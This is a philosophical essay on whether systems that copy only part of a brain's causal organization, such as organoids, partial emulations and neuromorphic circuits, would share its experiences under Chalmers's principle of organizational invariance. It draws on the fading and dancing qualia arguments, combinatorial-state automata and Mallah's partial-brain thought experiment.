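# Consciousness in systems that duplicate only part of a brain's causal organization

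## What does the principle of organizational invariance say?

According to the principle of organizational invariance, a brain's conscious experiences depend on how its parts affect one another, not on its material in itself. Any other system whose parts affect one another in the same way will have the same experiences, even if it is made of silicon chips. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) defends the principle with two thought experiments in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*.

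The principle is about complete copies, and no one has built a complete copy of a human brain. Several kinds of system do copy part of one. A cerebral organoid is a three-dimensional culture of neural tissue grown from stem cells. A partial emulation is a computer model that reproduces the components and connections of one portion of a particular brain. A neuromorphic circuit is hardware whose physical units act as neurons and synapses. Each of these matches at most a fragment of a brain's organization, and it is not obvious what, if anything, the principle implies about them.

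### Experience and functional organization

The word "experience" has a narrow meaning in this debate. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1974 that there is something it is like to be a conscious organism, and Chalmers adopted the phrase as a definition in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). Seeing red, hearing a clarinet, smelling mothballs and being in pain are all experiences, because there is something it is like to be in each state. People also call someone conscious when they mean that the person is awake or can report what is going on in their mind. A complete explanation of how a brain produces these abilities could still leave open why any experience comes with them. The principle concerns which systems have experiences and what the experiences are like, not why they have them. "Qualia", the word in the names of the two thought experiments, is a philosophers' term for the felt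 qualities of experience.

Functional organization is the pattern of causal interaction among a system's components, together with its inputs and outputs. To specify a functional organization, a theorist states how many components there are, how many possible states each one has, how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the components. The theorist does not specify what the components are or what physical form their states take.

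Very different materials can realize the same causal organization. For example, a system might have two components, each either on or off. The first comes on when an outside signal arrives, the second comes on one moment after the first, and the output follows the second. Two neurons could realize this organization, and so could two electrical relays or two people with flags. But the physical parts must stand in the causal relations these rules describe, even for inputs that never arrive. Kanai and Ma (2026) make this requirement explicit in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, where a correspondence that someone reads off a single recorded run after the fact does not count as an implementation.

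### The principle and its provisos

Chalmers's principle is that if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain has qualitatively identical experiences. Two systems that share their organization in this way are functional isomorphs. On this principle, an isomorph of someone tasting coffee has an experience exactly like that person's experience of the taste.

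The principle includes the words "at a fine enough grain" because every system has many functional organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. Chalmers points out that a brain, described coarsely, is probably a system of two components, the left and right hemispheres. Many other things could share that organization, and it would be absurd to credit them with a person's experiences. He therefore requires a description fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, he thinks the level of neurons is likely to suffice, though a coarser level might also work. If glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell) turn out to play a real part, they count as components too.

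Behavior determines how finely two systems must be compared, but to be isomorphs they must also have matching internal components and dependencies. An enormous lookup table that stored the right response to every possible history of inputs would behave like the original but work quite differently. For this reason, Kanai and Ma, who defend a refined version of the principle, consider matching behavior too weak a condition. They consider a molecule-by-molecule duplicate stronger than necessary, and admit that their own criteria do not single out one correct grain. The grain is even harder to choose for a fragment such as a slab of neural tissue in a dish. It has almost no behavior, so "fine enough to fix its behavioral dispositions" gives little guidance about how closely a copy would have to match it.

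The other proviso is that the two systems must be in corresponding states when they are compared. Chalmers imagines a sleeping twin whose brain might follow all the same rules as his own, component for component, but who does not share his waking experiences. The principle therefore does not cover a copy that is wired identically but whose activity does not correspond to the original's.

Chalmers intends the principle as a law of nature, not a truth of logic. He grants that one can coherently imagine an isomorph with no experience at all, but he denies that one could exist in a world with our laws, and he needs an argument for that denial.

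### Fading Qualia

On the opposing view, an isomorph of a conscious system could have no experience (absent qualia) or different experiences (inverted qualia), such as seeing blue where the original sees red. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known example of absent qualia, in which the people of China organize themselves to carry out the functional organization of a brain. It seems bizarre that a group mind would result. Chalmers answers that it seems just as bizarre that a hundred billion neurons should produce a mind, and they do. Since trading intuitions does little to settle the question, he argues by reductio, assuming the opposing view is true and examining what follows.

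Suppose that there is a silicon isomorph of Chalmers, called Robot, with no experience. Surgeons could in principle turn Chalmers into a copy of Robot in small steps. They replace one neuron with a chip that does the same local job, using transducers to convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. They then replace a neighboring neuron, and the two chips can exchange signals directly. They continue until no neurons remain. Every intermediate system has the same functional organization, so each behaves as Chalmers would.

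As chips replace his neurons, the subject is at a noisy basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, with a headache. His experience is rich at the start of the series and, by assumption, absent at the end. If it vanished all at once when a particular chip went in, a single neuron would make the difference between a full field of experience and nothing. That would be a discontinuity unlike any in the known fundamental laws, and it would occur at an arbitrary point. Otherwise, the experience fades. Chalmers gives the name Joe to a system somewhere in the middle, which sees tepid pink and hears a distant rumble. Joe still exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may well complain about the noise. He is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, but he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

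Chalmers finds it much more plausible that nothing faded. In that case Robot was conscious after all, and the assumption was false. He also considers an alternative proposed by John Searle, in which the patient realizes with horror that he is going blind while his mouth goes on describing red objects. But horror and amazement are new mental states, and some process in the system would have to correspond to them. The remaining neurons and the replacements function just as the original neurons did, so no process could correspond to the new thought.

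### Dancing Qualia

The Fading Qualia argument, if it works, shows only that isomorphs have some experience. It does not rule out inverted experiences, because a half-converted person whose reds had shifted towards blue need not be mistaken about anything. He would still see vivid colors and still see differences where he reported them.

For this case Chalmers again imagines a series of systems, this time from a person seeing red to a silicon isomorph that supposedly sees blue, with a step at every ten percent of replacement. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighbors in the series must have experiences different enough for one person to notice, if one person had both. These two systems differ in no more than a tenth of their makeup. Chalmers casts himself as one of them and calls the other Bill, who has a silicon circuit where Chalmers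 has a neural one.

Now surgeons build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch that determines which of the two circuits acts on the rest of the brain. Before the switch is flipped, he sees a red apple. Afterward he is the same system as Bill, apart from an idle neural circuit, so he sees a blue one. If the switch is flipped repeatedly, his experience alternates between red and blue. Yet the rest of his brain receives the same signals it would have received without the switching, so he doesn't startle, say that something odd is going on, or form any new judgment, even though he is looking straight at the apple. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's case, and he notes that it counts against absent qualia too, since experience could be made to flicker between vivid and tepid in the same way. According to Mogensen (2024),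 in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Chalmers now regards Fading Qualia as the stronger argument.

The switch need not control exactly one-tenth of the brain, but the share cannot be much larger. If it controlled half, one might reasonably suppose that flipping it produces a new person, and it would not be puzzling that a new person failed to notice a change. Chalmers guesses that 20 or 25 percent might be tolerable. He concedes that the argument cannot exclude an inversion between two shades so close that nobody could tell them apart, or one at the unattended edge of the visual field. It also does not directly cover isomorphs that run much faster or slower than a brain. He does not think any of these exceptions offers an opponent an attractive position.

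### The rational subject

Both arguments rely on the implausibility of someone being rational, paying attention and still being badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers argues that real patients who deny their own blindness are not counterexamples, because their capacity to form beliefs is damaged while Joe's is intact. Mogensen reports Block's objection that this begs the question, since Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his functional organization is normal, when the dispute is about whether functional organization is all that counts. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Mogensen's own reply relies on vagueness about what counts as brain activity and on a holistic view of how that activity produces experience.

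Partial duplicates raise a different problem with the same premise. A piece of visual cortex in a dish makes no judgments about its experience, if it has any. If that experience faded as chips replaced the neurons, nobody would be mistaken about it, so the absurdity the argument relies on would not arise. The principle as Chalmers states it still implies that if the tissue has experiences, so does its silicon isomorph, but here the thought experiments no longer support it directly. One would have to argue instead that a law of nature that holds for whole, rational brains is unlikely to stop holding for smaller systems. That is reasonable, but it is weaker support than Chalmers offers for people.

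Most people who reject the principle outright hold that biology matters. Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that what a neuron does may be inseparable from what it is. Some neurons, for example, fire partly to protect themselves from damaging by-products of metabolism. In his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026), he concludes that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle", because no chip could perfectly replace a neuron. Chalmers had already answered this objection in 1995. The principle applies only to isomorphs, and if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, there are no silicon isomorphs. This reply saves the principle, but the thought experiments would then describe something that could not happen, which presumably makes them weaker evidence. Block, on a podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll in January 2026, defended the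 milder view that the mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations may matter as well as the computations. He called a biological requirement "equally plausible" and said he had no really strong evidence for it. The dispute remains open, but partial duplicates are a puzzle even for someone who fully accepts the principle, and the main question about them is what follows if it is true.

### A sufficient condition

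According to the principle, if one system has a certain experience, any isomorph of it has an experience of the same kind. Being an isomorph of a conscious system is therefore sufficient for experience, but the principle does not make it necessary. One person's brain is not an isomorph of another's, and a dog's brain differs even more from either, yet Chalmers writes without hesitation about a dog's experience of color. For a system that does not duplicate the original's organization, he says, the principle "does not even come into play", so other evidence is needed to decide whether such a system is conscious.

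Mogensen notes that this is a modest claim. The principle could be true even if only neural tissue is ever conscious, provided that the laws of nature prevent anything else from having the right organization. Kanai and Ma also state their result as a conditional, and say it does not show that every simulation is conscious or that present-day computers meet the condition.

The principle can imply that a system has no experience only if the system is an isomorph of something that has none. Isomorphism is symmetric, so if the system did have experience, the principle would imply that the original had it too. A computer that shared the fine-grained organization of an organoid and was in the corresponding state would therefore have experiences if and only if the organoid did. The principle doesn't help determine whether the organoid has experiences, because the organoid is not an isomorph of any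 brain already known to be conscious. Settling that would require knowing which kinds of organization give rise to experience, which Chalmers lists among the questions his principle leaves unanswered.

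## When does a system duplicate part of a brain's organization?

Deciding whether a dish of neurons or a computer model matches part of a brain requires an exact account of what it takes for a physical system to have a given organization, and of what a part of an organization is. Chalmers (1994) addressed the first in *On implementing a computation*, where he proposed that a physical object implements a computation when the causes and effects inside it correspond to the steps the computation prescribes. He developed the idea in two longer papers, and extending it to parts takes only one more step.

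### Combinatorial-state automata

An account of when a system duplicates part of a brain's organization is useless if it fits everything. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite-state automaton, which is a list of a machine's possible states and the state that follows each one. A rock is never in the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. An automaton might alternate between two states, X and Y. If we label the rock's states over seven minutes X in the odd minutes and Y in the even ones, the rock alternates as the automaton requires. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one.

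Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that the rock matches only one run of the automaton, which is not enough to implement it. An implementation must go from X to Y however it came to be in X, but in slightly different surroundings the rock would have done something else. If the automaton has a rule that takes P to Q, the physical system must also be able to pass the same test for P: it would enter Q if it were in P, even if it never is. A videotape of someone's life passes through the right sequence of states but doesn't meet these requirements, because it can play out in only one way.

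Even this demand is too easy to meet. A system with a clock and a dial meets it for any automaton that has no inputs. The clock ticks reliably through a series of states, and each dial setting produces a new series, which can be paired with formal states that have not come up yet. Adding inputs makes the demand only a little harder to meet, because a system that has a dial and records all its past inputs will implement any automaton with the same input-output behavior. Chalmers attributes the problem to the states of these automata, which have no internal parts.

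His remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA. The state of a CSA is a list, [S1, S2, …, Sn], with one entry for each component, and each entry can take a finite number of values. The inputs form a list too. Each component has a rule that determines its next value from the current values of all the components and inputs, though many rules depend on only a few of them. To implement a CSA, a physical system must have a distinct region for each component, and the physical states of its regions and inputs must correspond to the formal values. Whenever these states correspond to some combination of values, they must reliably cause the regions to enter states that correspond to the values the rules prescribe.

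Implementing a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) is a strict requirement. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) describes a CSA with a thousand components that can each take ten values. A system implementing it would have to satisfy at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditions, one for every combination of values, though almost none of the combinations would ever arise. Chalmers also argues that a CSA description captures exactly what people mean by a system's causal organization. A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this organization, such as stretching the system or replacing a small part with another that does the same local job. Digestion is not an invariant, because metal parts with the same causal pattern would not break down food, but Chalmers argues that experience is one.

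Chalmers admits that the definition still has a loophole. If each component of a system stores a full record of what all the components held one step earlier, one can relabel the records to fit any rules. With three components, such a system triples in size at every step. After a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, so no real system is likely to satisfy the definition this way for long.

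That reassurance is weaker for small systems and short runs, and a fragment of a brain may be small. *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, by the medical physicist Jacques Mallah, describes a weighing scale with several weights, each twice as heavy as the one before and each with its own spot on the pan. The pointer's position reveals exactly which weights are present. Someone can therefore pair the pointer's positions with the answers to any yes-or-no question about binary numbers, such as whether a number is prime, and the scale will count as computing the answer. Mallah would forbid a pairing if a component's physical state reveals the earlier values of the components that controlled it, unless its formal value alone reveals them. Without some rule of this kind, it would mean nothing to say that a system has a particular small organization.

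### Fragments

One definition of a fragment builds on the CSA, although it goes beyond Chalmers's account. A fragment consists of some of the components of a CSA that describes a whole brain, each with its rule unchanged. Where a rule depends on a component that has been left out, the missing component's value becomes an input. The result is another CSA, with fewer components and more inputs. If the whole has a rule Si′ = fi(S1, …, Sn, I) for each component, the fragment keeps fi for the chosen components and adds the values of all the others to the input list I. The signals that a fragment would receive from the rest of the brain and from the body are its boundary inputs.

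A physical system duplicates a fragment of a brain when it implements the fragment's CSA, and it is a partial duplicate if it does not also implement the CSA of the whole brain. An intact brain implements the CSAs of all its own fragments, because the rules of those CSAs also hold in the intact brain. This is consistent with the account, since Chalmers expects any system that implements a complex computation to implement many simpler ones too, and denies that it has a single correct computation.

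Chalmers offers a precedent for treating missing parts as inputs. He discusses people who are blind, deaf and paralyzed, who plainly have minds although they seem to have no inputs or outputs. He argues that their brains do have inputs, namely stimulations of the optic nerve or the visual cortex, and would respond if these occurred. This, he says, "simply moves the boundary inward". Treating a fragment's missing parts as inputs moves the boundary further inward, so that it runs through the brain itself.

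Mallah takes the same approach to a computer with a monitor that would force it back onto a set sequence if it ever strayed, though it never does. He would leave the monitor out of the description and count its actions as inputs. That gives a different computation from the one that includes everything, but he thinks the two may be related closely enough to have the same consciousness. However, he does not think a row of switches that happens to show the right answer to a sum becomes a calculator just because someone would have corrected it if they had come by.

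### A brain with four components

A very small example makes the definition easier to use. Suppose that a brain has four components, A, B, C and D, each either on (1) or off (0), and that a prime marks a component's value one step later:

A′ = D  
B′ = A AND C  
C′ = B OR D  
D′ = NOT C

At each step, A copies D's previous state, B turns on if A and C were both on, C turns on if B or D was on, and D takes the opposite of C's previous state. Starting from (A, B, C, D) = (1,0,1,0), the brain goes to (0,1,0,0), then to (0,0,1,1), and then back to (1,0,1,0).

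If we keep only A and B, their rules are still A′ = D and B′ = A AND C, but C and D become boundary inputs. The pair has four possible states and four possible inputs, so a duplicate must satisfy sixteen conditions. Four of these involve an input that never occurs in the cycle, C off and D on. A duplicate would still have to turn A on and B off if it received that input.

The table shows the brain and the pair over four steps, with different inputs and with or without B flipped at the start. In the replay columns, C and D repeat the values they had in the undisturbed brain.

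| Step | Whole (A,B,C,D) | Whole, B flipped | Pair (A,B), replay | Pair, replay, B flipped | Pair, C and D at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,0,1,0 | 1,1,1,0 | 1,0 | 1,1 | 1,0 |
| 1 | 0,1,0,0 | 0,1,1,0 | 0,1 | 0,1 | 0,0 |
| 2 | 0,0,1,1 | 0,0,1,0 | 0,0 | 0,0 | 0,0 |
| 3 | 1,0,1,0 | 0,0,0,0 | 1,0 | 1,0 | 0,0 |
| 4 | 0,1,0,0 | 0,0,0,1 | 0,1 | 0,1 | 0,0 |

### Extent, detail and boundary

A copy can be partial in extent, with only some of the brain's components, but the number of components is a poor guide to what a fragment can do. A and B make up half of the brain, and their only connection runs from A to B, so their activity dies out once their inputs stop. C and D, the other half, act on each other. With their one boundary input, B, held at 0, they cycle indefinitely through (1,0), (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1). This cycle has four steps, while the undisturbed brain's has three.

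A copy can also be partial in detail, with components simpler than the originals. Suppose an engineer builds all four components but simplifies the rule for B to B′ = A. In the three-step cycle, A is never on unless C is on too, so the simplified brain behaves exactly like the original, and no recording of normal activity, however long, would reveal the error. Flipping B at the start wouldn't reveal it either. The difference appears only if something puts the brain in a state with A on and C off. One step later, the original B is off and the simplified B is on.

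Some simplification is harmless. Chalmers argues that a digital model can approximate a continuous process to any desired precision, and that noise in the brain would obscure differences as small as the tenth decimal place. The model might not do what the brain did on a given occasion, but it would do something the brain could have done if the noise had been slightly different.

Kanai and Ma put a related idea in mathematical form. Suppose we could measure the distance between two organizations and the distance between two experiences, and that the second distance is never more than L times the first. It follows directly that a copy whose organization lies within ε of the original's has an experience within L × ε of the original's. However, nobody has a value for L or an agreed way to measure either distance. If microscopic differences could greatly change experience, the measure of organization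 would have to include them. The result is more useful for simplified copies than for copies of a small part of a brain, since a copy of one percent of a brain is presumably not close to the whole brain on any sensible measure.

Finally, a system can be partial at its boundary, where the same fragment can be in very different situations. For example, its inputs may be missing. If someone holds C and D at 0, A and B fall silent after one step and stay silent, although both components still work properly.

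The inputs may instead come from a recording. If C and D are replayed from the undisturbed run, A and B do exactly what they did in the whole brain. The difference shows only when something disturbs them. In the whole brain, flipping B at the start changes C after one step, D after two and A after three, and the brain settles permanently into a different cycle, six steps long. Under replay, A and B are back to the states they would have been in by the next step. In the whole brain, B affects A through C and D, but B can't affect the recording that replaces them, so that loop is gone.

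Replaying the inputs at a fragment's boundary is different from replaying the fragment itself. When only the inputs are replayed, A and B still follow their own rules and would respond correctly to a different recording. A film of A and B going on and off would follow no rules, and would fail the CSA test for the same reason as the videotape of a person's life.

Finally, the inputs may be responsive. An engineer could attach a device that works out from B's activity what C and D would have done and sends those values to the pair. A flip of B would then reach A after three steps, as it does in the whole brain. If the device has two parts that follow the rules for C and D, the engineer has rebuilt the brain. But the device might instead look up the values in an enormous table with an entry for every possible history of B. The pair would then behave exactly as it does in the whole brain, but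 the complete system, including the table, would not be an isomorph of that brain.

Chalmers thought that even a CSA without inputs would be hard to implement by accident, because its parts have to depend on one another in the right way. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations, much like the ones Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. If Brown is right, an isolated piece of cortex is better described as a system whose inputs are all off than as a system with no inputs. The pair with C and D at 0 still has rules for what it would do if they came on, and those rules exclude most trivial implementations. Tissue that had lost every means of receiving a signal would no longer have these rules, so Brown's objection would apply to it in full.

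Brown also complains that CSAs don't represent algorithms clearly and that they are too powerful, partly because a CSA can perform any computation in a single step. Miłkowski (2011) largely agrees with Chalmers about implementation but objects to his requirement that every computation be specified as a CSA. These criticisms apply to the CSA as a general theory of computation, and they matter less when the aim is only to describe which parts of a brain affect which others.

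### What the principle implies for fragments

Suppose a surgeon removes a circuit from someone's visual cortex and keeps it alive, using a device to supply the signals it used to receive from elsewhere. An engineer then builds a silicon circuit with the same causal organization at a fine enough grain, puts it in the corresponding state and gives it corresponding signals. The two circuits are now isomorphs, so by the principle of organizational invariance they have exactly the same kind of experience, or neither has any. The same reasoning applies to a duplicate of any other part of a brain.

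Given this result, someone who accepts the principle has no reason to treat whether silicon cortex is conscious as a separate question from whether isolated living cortex is. The question about living cortex remains open.

Because the principle compares systems "under the same boundary inputs", a silicon copy of visual cortex that receives no signals should be compared with living visual cortex that receives no signals. Comparing it with the cortex of a person watching a film would not show that the copy sees the film. We also can't infer the circuit's experience from the person's, because the person's brain is not an isomorph of the circuit. The principle allows that the circuit has no experience, fragmentary experience (some of the contents of the person's experience without the others), or experience quite unlike the person's.

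It is less clear whether the source of the inputs matters. Chalmers's definition of functional organization includes how a system depends on its inputs, but not what produces them. If the system in question is the fragment alone, a circuit with live inputs and the same circuit with identical replayed inputs are therefore isomorphs, and the missing loop makes no difference to what either experiences. Anyone who thinks the loop does matter has to say that the experience belongs to a larger system that includes it. Kanai and Ma's condition of boundary adequacy requires a copy to include a counterpart for everything inside the boundary of the system it is meant to match. The condition doesn't settle where that boundary lies, but if experience depends on bodily regulation or on action in the world, the boundary includes the body and its surroundings, and a piece of cortex with recorded inputs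 falls far short of meeting the condition.

The result is also awkward for very small fragments, because two suitably wired electrical relays would implement the pair A and B. If two neurons had some experience just because they followed the rules A′ = D and B′ = A AND C, so would the relays, and so would parts of many household appliances. The right conclusion depends on the grain of description. Most people would conclude that the neurons have no experience, but one could also conclude that "on or off" is much too crude a description of a neuron, and that the relays don't duplicate the neurons at all.

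### Grain without behavior

For a whole brain, behavior determines the grain. A circuit in a dish has almost none of that behavior, but perhaps its outgoing signals could determine the grain instead.

The four-component brain shows why this won't be enough. A acts only on B, so the only signal leaving the pair is B. A single component with four possible values, one for each combination of A and B, could produce the same signal for every possible history of inputs. Every finite CSA has a one-part counterpart like this. If experience depends on organization, the outgoing signal can't show whether the two-part or the one-part organization is relevant, because it is the same for both.

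A fragment could also inherit its grain from the brain it came from. Its rules were taken from a CSA fine enough to fix the behavior of the whole person, and they stay the same when the rest of the person is missing. This is probably the best standard available for a computer model of one region of a particular brain, but it doesn't apply to tissue that was never part of a person. It also implies, oddly, that if one slab of cortex were cut from a brain and a physically identical one were grown in a laboratory, only the first would have a definite standard for what counts as a copy of it.

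Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept organizational invariance but add that the system's own dynamics should determine the right grain, because many grains are compatible with the same formal description. They want researchers to test the choice of grain by intervening on the system. One measure they mention is effective information, which is roughly how well a system's response to an intervention distinguishes between the states that could come next. A researcher could in principle calculate this for tissue in a dish, without behavioral evidence.

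An example from Kanai and Ma shows how intervening on a circuit can reveal a difference that its outputs don't. Their circuit has two binary components, x and y, and an input u, with the rules x′ = y and y′ = x XOR u (y comes on if exactly one of x and u was on). The output is x. One version of the circuit has two registers that it updates repeatedly. Another, "unfolded" version has a separate pair of parts for each time step up to some limit, and signals only pass forward. Up to that limit, the two versions give the same output for every possible series of inputs. But to hold y at a fixed value, a researcher has to clamp only one part in the version with registers and a whole row of parts in the unfolded version, where no single part is y. The two circuits therefore have different internal organizations.

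Interventions can reveal differences in organization without behavioral evidence, which makes them suitable for studying isolated fragments, but they do not establish which differences matter for experience. Ma and Kanai say that their criteria are necessary conditions and do not identify the organization that matters, and Kanai and Ma leave open that a system might support experience at more than one grain at once. Until someone has a way to choose a grain, applying the principle to a system and a fragment yields no single answer, because the system duplicates the fragment at some grains and not at others. This problem is more serious than a shortage of evidence for the principle, because it affects what the principle means for fragments.

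### Fragments that make no judgments

Evidence is also a problem, because the Fading and Dancing Qualia arguments require a rational subject, and a small circuit is not one. One solution is to replace the circuit while it is still part of a person's brain. Chalmers suggests that color experience might depend largely on a small area of the visual cortex. Suppose surgeons install a silicon duplicate of that area in a person who is looking at an apple, then switch back and forth between the two. The person notices no change. If the Dancing Qualia argument works, the silicon area contributes to the person's experience exactly what the neural area did.

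If we now remove both areas and give each the inputs it used to have, the argument no longer applies, because the person who would have noticed a difference is not there. To conclude that the two areas are still alike, we must also assume that whatever determines a circuit's contribution to a larger experience also determines what the circuit experiences alone, if anything. That assumption is plausible, but the thought experiment does not support it.

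A better defense is to ask where the principle would stop applying if it were a law of nature. Chalmers claims only that conscious beings with enough conceptual sophistication can judge their experience accurately. Dogs and newborn babies have no views about their experience of color. If the principle held only for creatures that can make such judgments, the material of the brain would be irrelevant to an adult's pain but might matter to a baby's. It is hard to believe that a law of nature has an exception like that. Chalmers similarly calls it arbitrary to accept the principle only for systems that surgeons could convert into one another step by step. The ability to judge one's experience seems to be part of the evidence for the principle, not a condition for it to apply.

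The same reasoning applies to pieces of cortex, but it is weaker there than for babies because nobody knows whether a piece of cortex has experiences. Nearly everyone believes that a baby does, and the principle implies that those experiences would be preserved if the material changed.

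## What happens to experience if parts of a brain are removed and the rest runs as before?

To implement a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), a system must be such that it would make the right transitions even from states it never enters. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that these unrealized possibilities cannot affect experience. If he is right, a circuit has the same experience during a run as a clockwork device that replays that run. A partial duplicate's experience would then not depend on whether it could respond correctly to signals it never receives.

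### Deleting what never happens

Bishop explains the idea with a machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel with three positions clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a brake stops it. If the brake stays off, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2 and 3 repeatedly, so removing the brake would not change what the wheel does.

He then imagines a robot whose program copies the functional organization of a conscious being. The robot looks at a red square and keeps reporting its color. Because the input never changes, the program follows a single path, and an engineer deletes the branches it doesn't take, one by one. After enough deletions the robot is clockwork and can only do one thing. Each robot in the series differs from the one before only in lacking some instructions it would never have used, so if the experience of red changed at some step, that loss would have to be the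 reason. Bishop finds that implausible and concludes that the clockwork robot sees red if the original does. By Putnam's method of labeling, a rock also goes through the clockwork robot's series of states, so the rock would see red too. Bishop takes this as a refutation of functionalism.

Chalmers replied that the deletions would gradually destroy the robot's beliefs. The Fading Qualia argument requires a subject who could be mistaken about their experience, but a robot that can only run through one preset series of states arguably makes no judgments. Its experience may therefore disappear along with its beliefs.

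Bishop had tried to block this kind of answer with the example of a broken sensor, in which a fault leaves the robot's image memory permanently holding a red square. The robot no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program is unchanged and reads the same data as before, so Bishop argues that its experience should continue, much like a hallucination of red. Chalmers answers that this robot resembles a blind person, whose thoughts still depend on one another in the usual way, whereas the clockwork robot has lost that dependence.

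Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, though it remains strange that parts that never act could matter. Mallah argues that an inactive part is still doing something in a sense, because the laws of motion govern it even when the forces on it cancel out. He also points out that if-then relations and feedback loops are the sort of thing a computationalist expects to matter for consciousness. Neither point will persuade someone who shares Bishop's intuition.

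### Mallah's partial brain argument

Chalmers's reply assumes that beliefs and experiences disappear together, but the engineer chooses the order of the deletions. Mallah pointed out in *The partial brain thought experiment* (2009) that the engineer could leave the robot's higher-order belief centers alone and turn only other areas, such as the visual system, into clockwork. The robot would presumably still believe it was seeing red. Either a clockwork visual system is enough for the experience of red, as Bishop thinks, or the robot is wrong about its own experience, which Chalmers considers implausible.

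Mallah accepts that the robot is wrong. To show how this could happen, he imagines surgeons removing pieces of a brain without replacing them, since he considers replacement parts a distraction. The remaining tissue receives exactly the signals that the missing pieces would have sent. Mallah admits that such signals are normally very improbable, and his later paper attributes them to extreme luck, though someone might be able to predict them for an artificial brain. The surgeons continue until nothing is left, and each neuron behaves exactly as it would have in the intact brain until it is removed.

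Experience can't stay the same as more of the brain is removed. The last few neurons are not complex enough for cognition, and the systems responsible for color vision, for example, will at some point be gone. Mallah also finds it implausible that experience would vanish suddenly, so he concludes that there must be less and less of it. It becomes more and more partial, losing some of its contents while keeping others. What remains need not grow dim like Joe's experience in Fading Qualia, though Mallah allows that it might become fuzzier.

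The remaining brain can't notice the loss, because noticing would change its activity, and its activity is the same as before. It keeps each belief until the tissue that holds it is removed, so its beliefs become less and less accurate. Mallah says that if the visual system is gone but the belief center is intact, the partial brain falsely believes that it is seeing.

He gives the example of a person adding two-digit numbers in their head. The intact brain thinks, "23 plus 45 equals 68. I didn't need to carry the one." Surgeons then remove the parts that handle the units digits, while the rest still receives its usual signals. The partial brain thinks, "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_. I didn't need to carry the one." It believes it has done a two-digit sum and is unaware that anything is missing, but it doesn't know that 3 plus 5 makes 8.

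This example is about knowledge, and Mallah does not base it on a model of real neurons, but it shows that a partial process can work perfectly. The tens column adds 2, 4 and any carry from the units column. If the boundary input had been a carried 1, the partial brain would have got 7_, so it is still calculating rather than repeating an answer.

A computationalist can use the argument to reply to Bishop. In the four-component brain, D cycles through the values 0, 0, 1. We could replace D with a clockwork part that steps through this sequence whatever C does, or remove D and supply the same sequence from outside. In both cases, A, B and C carry on as before. If clockwork parts contribute nothing to experience, Bishop's series of robots is equivalent to a series of smaller and smaller partial brains, and experience can disappear over the series without the robot ever being able to tell.

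But Mallah acknowledges that people who reject the principle of organizational invariance can give the same reply. They can say that only the neurons in a half-converted brain have experience, so Chalmers's subject loses his experience bit by bit as chips replace his neurons, without ever knowing it. In the later paper, Mallah concludes that neural replacement arguments fail, whether they are made for computationalism or against it.

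### Could experience end suddenly?

Mallah gives little argument against a sudden end to experience in his first paper, and in the later one he says only that it is unlikely because brains vary so much. Presumably he means that if healthy brains differ in size and wiring, no exact number of components is likely to be critical. Chalmers objects that a sudden end would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature, and adds that replacing a few molecules within a neuron might then be enough to end experience.

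That argument is stronger for replacement than for removal. When a chip takes over from a neuron, the organization stays the same, so it couldn't explain a sudden change in experience. Removal alters the organization, and can do so abruptly. Signals in the four-component brain travel round three loops: from B to C and back, from C to D and back, and from A through B, C and D to A again. All three pass through C, so if we remove C and replay its signals, no loops remain, although the other components go on switching exactly as before. If experience required feedback, this one removal would end it. A human brain has far too many loops for most single neurons to be so important, but surgeons could remove neurons in an order that made one of them this important near the end.

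A smooth law can also produce a sharp drop. Sebastián and Martínez proposed an example in 2024, which Mogensen discusses. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. Vividness settles where the right-hand side is zero, which means that either H = 0 or L + H² − H⁴ = 0. At L = 0 the stable level is H = 1. As L falls to −¼, the stable level declines only to about 0.71, and below −¼ the only level left is zero. Losing a few more neurons at that point would therefore extinguish an experience that was still fairly vivid. Mogensen objects that nothing suggests vividness really follows this equation. Besides, H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero on its way down, and the equation alone doesn't tell us whether the descent takes a moment or a long time.

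Mogensen gives his own defense of the idea that experience would end suddenly. If someone writes the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no longer a sentence on the page. Similarly, whatever carries the content of an experience might degrade while the content stays the same, until the whole experience disappears.

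He has silicon replacement in mind, and the analogy suits it, but removing parts of a brain is more like erasing words from a sentence. The remaining words may still describe something, as "Teru is wearing socks" does, though less than the full sentence did. They may also be legible but describe nothing, like "is brightly". If experience works like this, it could lose contents gradually and then end while plenty of tissue is still active. Mallah's conclusion is probably right for some removals, but his argument gives no reason to expect every working remnant to have some share of the original experience.

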